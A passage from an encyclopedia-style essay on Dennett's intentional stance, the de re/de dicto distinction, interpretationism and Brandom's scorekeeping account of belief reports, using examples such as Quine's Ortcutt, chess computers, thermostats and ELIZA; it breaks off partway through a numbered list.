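# The intentional stance and de re attribution: what predicting behaviour shows about inner representation and agency

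## What de re attribution and the intentional stance are

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a person, an animal or a machine will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described it under that name in 1971. A de re attribution (Latin for "about the thing") reports that a system believes or wants something of a particular object, and stays true whichever correct description of the object the speaker uses. A de dicto attribution ("about what is said") describes things as the system itself takes them to be. Some philosophers call de re reports "transparent" and de dicto reports "opaque".

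Parents make de re attributions without thinking about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a preschooler named Davy has just met his new teacher and finds her too strict. His mother tells his father, "Davy thinks Mrs. Sanchez is too strict." She chose her words for her husband. Davy does not know the teacher's name or that she is Mexican, though his mother could equally well have called her "the new Mexican teacher". What the mother says is true, and the father can use it to predict some reluctance on Monday morning and to work out which teacher to talk to. But he has not learned how Davy picks the teacher out, whether by her voice or by the room she teaches in.

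### The three stances

People predict behaviour from beliefs and desires so routinely that they hardly notice doing it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she is coming to tonight's party, so we expect him to stay away. This prediction needs only one desire, one belief and the assumption that Jay will act sensibly on them.

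In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked when this method works and what its success amounts to. His main example was a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could use any of three methods, which Dennett called stances.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energy through the circuits until the machine prints its output. This method would work in principle, and one can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance ("nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in"). But a game of chess involves too many variables for the calculation to be feasible.

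Someone taking the *design stance* ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that each part performs its function, so the prediction fails if a part breaks. With the program in hand, they can work out the machine's reply to any move by following the instructions. The machine can be described in terms of large parts, such as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or small ones, such as transistors and switches. A typist takes the same stance when expecting a bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin.

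By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still use the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine is well designed as well as in working order, and asking which move would be most rational given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has. For example, Dennett's own prediction might depend on whether he thought the computer had information about his inability to see four moves ahead, or about his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. He called such predictions "very precarious". They go wrong if the opponent mistakes the machine's goals or information, if no single move is best, if the opponent is worse than the machine at finding the best move, or if the design has a flaw. They were still right often enough to be useful. The predictor chooses which stance to take,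 so one person can, without inconsistency, treat the same computer as an adversary during the game, as a design when improving the program, and as a physical object when repairing it.

People used this method before there were computers. If a mouse can see a cat at the mousehole on its left and cheese at the one on its right, we can predict without maze experiments that it will go right. We do this by crediting the mouse with beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and with desires to eat and to avoid the cat.

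Dennett's definition of an intentional system requires only that someone can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The calculation is the same whether we call what we ascribe "beliefs", "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". He also denied that a correct prediction is evidence of how the system works inside, since the predictor assumes "no particular picture of the system's design". He offered to bet that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The bet is safe because mathematicians are designed well enough to want the right answer and to get it. It would be just as safe with any Martians we could talk to, whatever they had in their heads.

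Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He also explained in more detail how to use the strategy. The predictor first attributes the beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. In practice, these are the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The predictor then attributes the desires the system ought to have, and works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. False beliefs are allowed, but each needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

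Anyone who follows these instructions lists the beliefs in their own words. We put "cat" and "cheese" on the mouse's list without asking what a mouse has in place of those concepts. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, the logician Quine (1956) wrote that we may treat a mouse's fear of a cat as its fearing true a certain English sentence. He considered this unnatural but not wrong, like calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. The choice of words seems to matter little for a mouse, but it matters a good deal in Quine's main example. Explaining why requires a more exact statement of the distinction between de re and de dicto.

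### The substitution test

Let S be the system, *a* an object and F a property. The two forms of report are:

- De dicto: S believes that F*a*.
- De re: *a* is such that S believes it to be F.

The usual way to tell them apart is to swap one term for another that refers to the same object and see whether the truth of the sentence can change. In "Jill kicked the ball" it cannot. If the ball is Davy's favourite birthday present, then Jill kicked Davy's favourite birthday present. De re reports behave like the sentence about Jill, and de dicto reports do not. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the same object:

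- From "*a* is such that S believes it to be F", it follows that *b* is such that S believes it to be F.
- From "S believes that F*a*", it does not follow that S believes that F*b*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* illustrates the difference with Sally, who watches a man laughing across a room and thinks, "He is happy." The man is her brother, but she does not realise it. Sally believes of her brother that he is happy. It does not follow that she believes that her brother is happy, since she does not think of the laughing man as her brother.

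Word order does not reliably show whether a report is de re or de dicto. "Davy thinks Mrs. Sanchez is too strict" has the de dicto form, with the name inside the belief clause, yet everyone at home takes it de re. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, a philosopher named McKay says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics". The word "I" identifies whom Alice's belief concerns but not how she thinks of him, since she does not think of him as "I". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, a report is de re when the speaker describes the object as the speaker sees fit, whether or not the believer would accept the description. Davy's mother would therefore have no reason to take back her remark if he protested that he knew no Mrs. Sanchez.

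Much of the literature since the 1980s disputes that ordinary belief sentences, such as the one about Davy, are systematically ambiguous between a de re and a de dicto reading. Several critics attribute the difference to conversational context instead. But the longer form, "*a* is such that S believes it to be F", passes the substitution test on almost any account.

### Ralph and the two sightings of Ortcutt

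Quine imagined a man called Ralph who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat under questionable circumstances and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a gray-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and would never suspect of spying. Ralph doesn't know that the two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If asked about Ortcutt by name, he will sincerely say that Ortcutt is not a spy.

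Quine's difficulty was that standard logic seemed to offer no stable way of asking whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy. The formula ∃*x*(Ralph believes that *x* is a spy) is true only if some man satisfies the condition "Ralph believes that *x* is a spy", and whether a man satisfies a condition does not depend on how he is described. But Ortcutt appears to satisfy this condition when described as the man in the brown hat and to fail it when described as the man at the beach.

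Quine's remedy was to take the name out of the belief clause. He let belief relate either two things, a believer and a proposition, or three, a believer, a property and an object. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, a defence of Quine that borrows his title, writes the two forms like this:

- Believes (Ralph, [Ortcutt is a spy])
- Believes (Ralph, *x*[*x* is a spy], Ortcutt)

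In the two-place form, where Ortcutt's name is inside the brackets, replacing it with another name for the same man can make a true attribution false. This can't happen in the three-place form, where the name is outside the brackets.

The table lists the verdicts that follow from Quine's story. The last column adds what each report would lead us to expect, assuming Ralph wants spies caught.

| Report | Kind | True? | Behaviour to expect from it |
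|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | de dicto | yes | Ralph follows or reports the man when he sees the hat |
| Ralph believes that the man at the beach is a spy | de dicto | no | Alarm at the beach, which will not come |
| Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy | de dicto | yes | Ralph treats the gray-haired man as a respectable citizen |
| Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy | de dicto | no | Ralph denounces Ortcutt by name, which he will not do |
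| Ortcutt is such that Ralph believes him to be a spy | de re | yes | Ralph acts against Ortcutt on some occasion |
| Ortcutt is such that Ralph believes him not to be a spy | de re | yes | Ralph trusts Ortcutt on some occasion |

Both de re reports are true, but they do not show that Ralph contradicts himself. That would require a further report, that Ortcutt is such that Ralph believes him to be both a spy and not a spy, and Quine denied that the first two reports imply it. Ralph has never put the two thoughts together because he has never had reason to.

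Now suppose that Ortcutt is about to knock on Ralph's door. The two de re reports don't help us predict what Ralph will do, since one suggests that he will call the police and the other that he will offer a drink. We need to know whether Ortcutt is wearing the hat, which the de dicto report identifies as the cue for Ralph's suspicion. For other purposes we need the de re report, which identifies the man Ralph will suspect. Someone who wants to warn Ortcutt needs it, and so does a police officer who has Ortcutt's name on file but has never heard of any hat.

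Often the cue and the object go together, and the difference between them doesn't affect the prediction. The mouse sees the cat in only one way that matters for predicting what it will do, so "the mouse believes of the cat that it is to the left" works as well as any subtler description. When appearance and fact differ, a predictor has to track appearance. Dennett used such a case against behaviourist psychology in 1971. A man is trained to press the button under the longer of two displays, then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads distort the apparent length of a line. He will press the button under the line that looks longer to him, whatever its actual length.

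### Mode of presentation, exportation and internal representation

Ralph has two ways of thinking of one man. The German logician Gottlob Frege, writing in 1892, called a way of thinking of an object a *mode of presentation*. Lois Lane thinks of one man both as Superman and as Clark Kent, and on Frege's theory a correct report of her belief has to indicate which mode of presentation it involves. That is why "Lois believes that Superman is strong" can be true while "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is false. McKay's sentence about Alice is awkward for Frege's theory because it seems true but doesn't indicate a mode of presentation.

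*Exportation* is the step from "S believes that the F is G" to "S believes of the F that it is G". Quine took this step in his example of Ralph, who believes that the man at the beach is not a spy. Exportation gives "Ralph believes of the man at the beach that he is not a spy". Since that man is Ortcutt, we can then conclude "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy". This conclusion omits the mode of presentation, "the man at the beach", and nobody who hears only the conclusion can recover it.

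Quine thought the step was valid in general. Others have doubted it, because it would mean that someone who has merely reasoned that there must be a shortest spy has a belief about a particular person. In everyday speech, people make such attributions more freely than the doubters would allow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which a commanding officer says that the shortest member of the platoon should go first tomorrow. The officer doesn't know who that is, but the captain does, and tells the sergeant, "The CO wants Smith to go first." The sergeant learns from this sentence exactly what will satisfy the officer, even though the officer may never have thought of Smith. The sentence is clearly useful, though whether it is strictly true is open to argument.

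An *internal representation* is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. Philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations disagree about what those representations are like. Jerry Fodor held that they are sentences in an inner language of thought. Fred Dretske considered simpler cases, such as marine bacteria whose internal magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. One can say the magnets represent the direction of safe water, because their function is to indicate it. Dretske did not count this as belief, because he thought belief requires many such systems working together and some capacity to learn.

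Modes of presentation are easily confused with internal representations. Ralph's conduct and answers show that he thinks of Ortcutt in two ways, but we can know this without knowing in what form his brain stores either. A system may also contain nothing that corresponds to the belief we find it useful to attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early. It is useful for an opponent to attribute that aim to the program, but the programmers wrote no such instruction, and none can be quickly derived from the instructions they did write. The habit is a by-product of many specific strategies.

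"De re" and "de dicto" are first of all labels for reports, and it takes further argument to show that they also mark two kinds of belief. Quine opened his paper with a different contrast, between wanting a particular sloop and wanting any sloop at all, or "mere relief from slooplessness". Crawford complains that commentators routinely confuse this with the contrast between three-place and two-place belief. Ralph's case shows that the two contrasts differ, because "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is a de dicto report even though Ralph suspects a particular man.

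### Three questions and four positions

We can ask of any de re attribution whether it helps predict what the system will do, whether it tells us how the system represents the object, and whether its truth makes the system an intentional agent, meaning one that acts on beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. A yes to the first question doesn't imply a yes to the other two. Davy's father can predict his son's behaviour from a remark that teaches him nothing about how Davy represents Mrs. Sanchez. This case can't test whether prediction can succeed without agency, because everyone agrees that Davy is an agent. The chess computer is a better test, because its opponents predicted its moves by treating it as a believer, and in 1971 Dennett declined to say whether it really was one.

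Philosophers have taken four main positions on these questions. The first, interpretationism, is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. The second is that a de re attribution is made partly from the attributor's standpoint, since it is the attributor who specifies which object the belief is about. The third is that de re belief is a special link between a mind and an object, of a kind that perception can establish but description alone cannot. The fourth is that de re attributions may be enough to predict what a system does, but explaining it requires describing how the system itself represents things.

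## The view that a system has whatever beliefs best predict it

In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether the chess computer really had beliefs. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he answered with a form of interpretationism. He began with two ways of understanding a question such as whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge. It might be like asking whether she has caught a certain virus, in which case the answer is a fact about her insides and observers can only make good guesses at it. Or it might be like asking whether she has style, in which case the answer depends on the questioner's interests. Dennett thought there was some truth in both. He held that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but that we can discern beliefs only by taking the intentional stance and confirm them only by seeing how well the stance works.

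Stated more exactly than before, the view is a biconditional:

- S believes that *p* if and only if the intentional stance reliably predicts S's behaviour and the most predictive interpretation of S includes the belief that *p*.

The "if" half is the bolder claim, because it implies that once the predictions succeed, no further fact about the system's insides could show that it lacks the belief. Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, wrote that a system whose performance we can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system "whatever its innards". Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique first published in 1981, retells Dennett's example of two robots that behave like a woman called Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes as similar to Mary's as you like. The other, Sally, gives the same outputs for the same inputs but computes them very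 differently, so its delays and errors may not match Mary's. Anyone who can predict Mary's actions from a list of beliefs and desires can use the same list for Ruth and Sally, so an interpretationist concludes that all three have the same beliefs.

One argument for the view is that people with the same belief may have little else in common. Suppose Jacques shoots Pierre, a fellow Frenchman, in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests Jacques, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris learns of it from *Pravda*. All four now believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. Dennett thought it unlikely that their brains share a single state, because they came to believe this in such different ways and it matters to them for such different reasons. Yet attributing that belief to each of them helps us predict what he will do.

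Another argument for interpretationism is moral: we hold people responsible only if they have beliefs and desires. If believing that snow is white were a type of brain state, and scientists found no state common to everyone we credit with that belief, it would seem to follow that there was no such belief. Under interpretationism, such a discovery would not threaten belief or responsibility, and Stich identifies this as one of the view's main attractions for Dennett.

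### When an explanation is good enough

The view needs a standard of good prediction. Without one, as Dennett pointed out, a lectern would count as having beliefs. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett ruled the lectern out because we already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs to fit.

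Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) judge an explanation by its accuracy, power and tractability. Roughly, an accurate explanation makes true predictions, a powerful one predicts a lot that we could not have predicted without it, and a tractable one lets us work its predictions out. Their examples are a falling apple, someone buying coffee, and the early chatbot ELIZA.

Suppose we say that a falling apple wants to reach the ground and believes that straight down is the quickest way. This predicts the direction of its fall, but not that an apple dropped from five metres will land after about one second. It also wrongly suggests that an apple caught on a shelf will try to roll off. Elementary physics gives the right prediction in all three cases with hardly more effort.

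If the buyer wants coffee and believes that the café sells it, we can expect her to join the queue and pay, and to try the place next door if the machine is broken. A complete physical description would in principle predict her movements more exactly, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, played a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and turning the user's own words into a question. It can look like the coffee buyer at first, because a user who mentioned her mother might guess the next question by supposing that ELIZA wanted to know about her family. But a nonsensical sentence containing the word "mother" could set off the same response, which we would not expect from someone with a real interest in her family. We can predict both responses from ELIZA's rules, which are simple enough for a person to follow.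 Attributing beliefs to ELIZA is therefore less accurate than using the rules and saves little work, whereas it saved a great deal of work with the chess programs of 1971.

### Beliefs as patterns

More accurate methods of prediction are often harder to use, so we accept some errors for the sake of an easier method. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that such a method can pick out something real and need not be just a convenient fiction, and he used the idea of compression to explain how.

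Dennett printed six pictures, or "frames", each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, the program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so that the rows together formed five black squares. It then added varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett called a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. If a shorter description exists, the series has a real pattern, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

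Suppose that stating the rule "ten black, ten white" takes 50 bits, and that stating how many dots break the rule takes another 10. The sender must then identify those dots. If *k* of the 900 dots break the rule, there are C(900, *k*) ways to choose which dots these are, so identifying them takes about log₂ C(900, *k*) bits.

| Noise | Dots that break the rule | Bits to identify them | Total bits, including the rule |
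|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 70 | 130 |
| 10% | 90 | 418 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 725 | 785 |
| 33% | 297 | 818 | 878 |
| 50% | 450 | 895 | 955 |

With 1% noise, the rule greatly shortens the message. With 33% it barely shortens it, and with 50% it lengthens it, even though the same program produced the frame. Often we don't need to know which dots are wrong, so "black squares with 25% noise" is enough. Like this shorter message, a prediction from beliefs and desires leaves out a great deal and is sometimes wrong, but it does much better than chance.

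Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to move from dots to minds. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. The rule has no exceptions and every cell is visible, so we could predict everything by applying the rule repeatedly. But one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of moving clusters of cells, and that computer could play chess. By one estimate, such a machine would need about ten trillion cells.

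Suppose two people try to predict the chess machine's next move. One knows only the rule, and has to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The other has worked out which clusters stand for which chess pieces, and looks for White's best move using only the chess position, which fits into about 256 bits at four bits a square. The second person will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, and can't predict what most individual cells will do. But the pattern this person relies on is as real as the black squares. This is a good case for interpretationism because someone who made only the physical predictions would get them all right and still miss something.

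### How a thermostat comes to have beliefs about a room

Nothing so far explains how a belief comes to be about one object rather than another. Dennett approached this question by considering the simplest system he could find, a thermostat.

We might attribute about half a dozen beliefs to a thermostat, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett considered this too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaced the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. Nothing inside the thermostat determines what the letters stand for. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

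Next, Dennett imagined giving the thermostat more ways to find out about the temperature. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled up and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and some geography, so that on learning that it is in Winnipeg in December it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. He then had it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. All of this requires far more complicated machinery inside, and each state of the device now takes part in many more inferences.

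Each addition to the thermostat makes it harder to use for anything but heating a room. A plain thermostat could control the temperature of a water tank without any internal change, whereas the enriched one would detect that its surroundings had changed and go into a different state. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work. At that point, according to Dennett, we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He denied that real representation begins at any "magic moment" between thermostats and people.

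Even the plain thermostat's state is about a particular boiler, the one it is attached to. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the one in your cellar for much the same reason. If someone secretly swapped you with your double on a planet you couldn't distinguish from Earth, you would not notice that the boiler was a different one. So the object a belief is about depends partly on where the believer is. Dennett remarked in a note that various later ideas about de re belief descend from this simple one, which he pursued in "Beyond Belief" (1982).

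Dennett made the same point with a vending machine in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The machine is built to accept American quarters, and a quarter puts it into an internal state, Q. If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which also put it into Q. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but it now makes a mistake when an American quarter puts it into Q, because the correct coin is a quarter-balboa. Someone who examined only the circuits could learn how the machine sorts coins but not which country's coins its states are about.

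The vending machine gets its purpose from its owners, and Dennett thought that animals similarly get theirs from natural selection. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objected that people attributed beliefs to each other for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He saw no reason to require more than the way an animal relates to its actual and possible surroundings. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses the related question of whether a language model's words merely inherit their meaning from human writing.

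Many people refuse to count a plain thermostat as a believer. Bennett sympathised, and proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires only when doing so unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. If all a sea creature does is wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe its behaviour without mentioning what it wants, and mentioning it adds nothing. But if an animal finds food in many places and catches it in many ways, "it does whatever it thinks will get it food" may be the only description that fits all those episodes and no others. The plain thermostat fails this test, though the enriched one could pass.

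The computer scientist John McCarthy saw less reason to exclude the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he wrote that calling a thermostat intentional is like admitting 1 or 2 to the number system, and that what people know about their thermostats is often easiest to express in terms of belief, even though the person who repairs them thinks about them differently. Little in the rest of the theory depends on who is right. Both sides agree that attributing beliefs to a thermostat helps very little, and that such attributions help more as a system's behaviour becomes more varied.

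### Why internal representations come second

Dennett held that when the intentional stance works on a system, we first credit the system with beliefs and only then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. In his view, a state is a representation because of the part it plays in regulating the behaviour of a system that the stance already fits.

Dennett did not dismiss Fodor's hypothesis of a language of thought. Engineers who try to extend a machine's abilities find that adding ten per cent more inputs can make it many times more complicated. The brain is finite yet keeps learning new words and skills, so it must use some very efficient way of representing things, and human language is the only example we have. Dennett thought this was a good reason to investigate the hypothesis, but not to assume that it is true. He considered it established beyond doubt, as an empirical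 matter, that beliefs and desires reveal a pattern in behaviour. It is a further empirical claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour, and someone can reject this second claim without giving up the first.

*Real Patterns* illustrates how different processes can produce similar patterns. Dennett made a new frame by scattering black dots around five centres, densely in the middle and more thinly further out. He then placed a window, one dot wide and three dots high, at random positions, each time changing all three dots to the majority colour. After enough rounds, the blurred clouds became black bars with fairly sharp edges. The result looks much like the original frames, though this time no one had programmed "ten black, ten white". Beliefs may similarly look sharper than whatever lies behind them because we report them in separate words. This fits Dennett's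 earlier point that a correct prediction is no evidence of how a system works inside.

### Believers who reason badly

Dennett's method starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational, but people are not. A perfectly rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could never get a sum wrong. Stich thought this was a devastating problem. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at doing sums in his head, rather than that he is a cheat or believes a quarter is worth 23 cents. In another example, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. In both of these ordinary explanations, we credit someone with beliefs but deny that he drew the right conclusion from them.

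We also need such explanations to assign blame. Stich imagined a safety engineer, Oscar, who fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. Oscar's data implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but deriving it required a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident. We excuse Oscar because he did not believe the equation, whereas an ideally rational system with his data would have.

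Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. One is that when a person's beliefs conflict, the intentional stance gives no coherent description of them, and we have to treat the person more like a faulty machine. Stich thought this was plainly wrong about the boy at the lemonade stand. The reply is closer to the truth about mistakes we can't imagine making ourselves. If a factory worker says he had memorised the instruction to order an evacuation if the red light flashed, and saw it flash, but it never occurred to him to give the order, we start looking for a hidden motive.

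Stich also did not think evolution would close the gap between people and the ideal. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will probably acquire many false beliefs about which foods are poisonous, and may live longer because of them.

The other reply is to keep the ideal but allow for particular weaknesses of memory and reasoning, choosing the combination that best predicts the person. In 1971 Dennett compared this to adding a rule to chess that permits a fixed number of illegal moves. He later granted that people correct the ideal from experience, but insisted that it remains the underlying framework. Stich preferred this reply but wanted to do without the ideal. In his view we compare other people with ourselves, which is why familiar mistakes don't trouble us and bizarre ones do. He also took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour. On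 this account, saying that Tom and Boris share a belief only means that their inner states are similar enough for the purpose of the conversation.

The objection counts more against Dennett's method than against the biconditional. The biconditional requires the most predictive interpretation, which in the boy's case will be that he knows what the coins are worth but is bad at subtraction. This interpretation predicts that he will give other customers the wrong change too, sometimes in their favour. But an interpretationist can't drop every assumption about how the system reasons. As Dennett argued in 1971, unless we assume that a system draws some conclusions from its beliefs, we can't rule out its doing something "utterly stupid", so we can't predict anything from the attribution.

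Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that predicting a system from its beliefs and desires does not require assuming that it is rational. When a robot vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on, one observer expects it to head for the kitchen because it wants to recharge, believes the docking station is there, and will do what is rational. A second observer attributes the same belief and desire but replaces the assumption of rationality with a rule that the robot turns towards whichever room it believes the docking station to be in. This observer could add a rule that under certain conditions the robot turns in a full circle and stops. The two observers will often make the same prediction, but the second does not rely on the idea of rationality. An observer may also assume rationality without attributing mental states, for example by predicting a thermostat's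 behaviour on the basis that it is well adapted to the goal of keeping a room warm, without supposing that it desires anything.

Datteri concludes that much of the research on whether people take the intentional stance towards robots tests only half of that stance. The most developed questionnaire, by Marchesi and colleagues (2019), shows 34 scenes with the humanoid robot iCub. In one scene, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards, and participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Their answers may show whether they describe the robot in mental terms, but they don't show whether they expect it to act sensibly on what it believes and wants.

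An experiment with one-year-olds comes closer to testing both halves. Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one group of infants a ball that took a curved path around an obstacle. Another group saw the ball take the same path with no obstacle. Both groups then saw the ball with no obstacle present. The infants who had seen the ball avoid the obstacle were more surprised by the familiar curved path than by a new, straight one. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available route to its goal, which is a narrow but definite standard of rationality.

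Dennett offered no such standard. When asked what rationality is, he answered, "I don't say." This makes the biconditional less definite than it looks, since two people who attribute the same beliefs and desires to a system may disagree about what it would be rational for it to do. We also can't always tell from behaviour whether to change the attributed beliefs and desires or the standard of rationality. Suppose the vacuum cleaner turns away from the kitchen. We could say that it acted irrationally, or, as Datteri notes, that it believes there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room. Further observation might decide between these, but not in every case.

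### Whether belief depends on the observer

If having beliefs depends on whether the intentional stance is useful, the same thing could seemingly be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. A householder may find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room warmer, while an engineer has no need to. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. By tracking every particle on Wall Street, they can calculate days ahead where the Dow Jones index will close, without ever thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. From the Martians' point of view, people would seem to have no beliefs.

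Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Someone who doesn't see what those movements have in common has missed a pattern, however good their predictions are. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

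This is a good answer to Nozick. It fits the compression account of patterns, because the length of a thing's shortest description does not depend on how clever the reader is. The householder and the engineer then differ in which method each finds convenient.

Dennett accepted, though, that belief does depend on the observer in a more limited way. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree in general outline and both predict her well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will take her own life. Each is right on some of these occasions and counts his own failures as noise, and neither can improve by learning from the other's successes. Dennett held that in such a case there is no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the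 Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Dennett thought rival interpretations could differ more deeply than that, since Brown and Jones sometimes predict different events.

The biconditional sometimes does not settle what a system believes, because two interpretations may predict it equally well. This does not make belief a matter of opinion, since it may be an objective fact that the two are equally good. Dennett expected such ties to matter little in practice for anything as complex as a human being. McCarthy had compared the problem to breaking a code, where the more text we have, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both fit.

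Stich noticed a harder case for the view in one of Dennett's replies to him. Dennett had conceded that some startling discoveries could change our minds about who has beliefs, such as the discovery that certain "people" are organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Yet the puppets' behaviour would be just as predictable after the discovery as before. If predictability were all there is to having beliefs, the discovery should make no difference. Bennett's condition doesn't help here, since the puppets' behaviour can be as varied as anyone's. Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up all its replies in an enormous table raises a similar doubt.

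An interpretationist could say that the puppets do have beliefs, or could add a requirement. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, and supplemented interpretationism, on which it is enough only under certain background conditions. One such condition might be that the system's own internal processes, rather than someone else's decisions, produce its behaviour. That would exclude the puppets, but it would also weaken the protection that made the view attractive, since a discovery about what goes on inside people could then show that they have no beliefs.

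## The view that de re attributions speak from the attributor's standpoint

Interpretationists ask what makes it true that a system has a certain belief, whereas the philosopher Robert Brandom asked what a speaker does when she reports someone else's belief. In chapter 8 of *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argued that de re and de dicto reports can describe the same belief but differ in whose opinions the speaker relies on when she chooses her words. Davy's mother could say "Mrs. Sanchez" because she herself accepts that the new teacher is Mrs. Sanchez, even though Davy has no opinion on the matter.

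Brandom compared conversation to a game in which every player keeps score. Someone who makes an assertion takes on a *commitment*, which means that others may ask for reasons and hold the speaker to whatever follows from the assertion. A speaker with good enough reasons is *entitled* to the commitment. Players keep track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, and their scores often differ. For Brandom, to believe something is to have the kind of commitment one would express by asserting it.

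What follows from an assertion depends on what else one accepts. Suppose Adams says that the inventor of bifocals did not invent the lightning rod. Anyone who knows that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals can conclude that, if Adams is right, Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Adams would not draw this conclusion, because he thinks someone else invented bifocals. In *Week 10 Handout*, Brandom points out that we can combine a person's claim with other things that person accepts or with things we accept. In a de dicto report, we keep to what the person accepts. In a de re report, we use our own opinions to pick out the object and the person's to say what he believes about it. "Adams believes of Franklin that he did not invent the lightning rod" can therefore be true even if Adams is sure that Franklin invented it.

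### The prosecutor and the witness

Brandom's main example is a courtroom dispute. A prosecutor says that the defence lawyer believes a pathological liar to be a trustworthy witness. The lawyer denies this and says she believes only that the man who has just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor agrees that she believes this, and adds that the evidence shows the man is a pathological liar.

The lawyer has some reason to complain, because the prosecutor makes it sound as though she would trust a man she took to be a liar, but they are talking about the same belief. In *Handout Week 9*, Brandom gives a shorter version of the quarrel and a wording that would settle it: the lawyer claims *of* a habitual liar *that* he is a credible witness. The prosecutor is responsible for the words between "of" and "that", and the lawyer for the words after "that".

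The handout also states the general rule. Let S be the speaker, A the attributor, and *t* and *t*′ two terms for an object:

1. S claims that F*t*.
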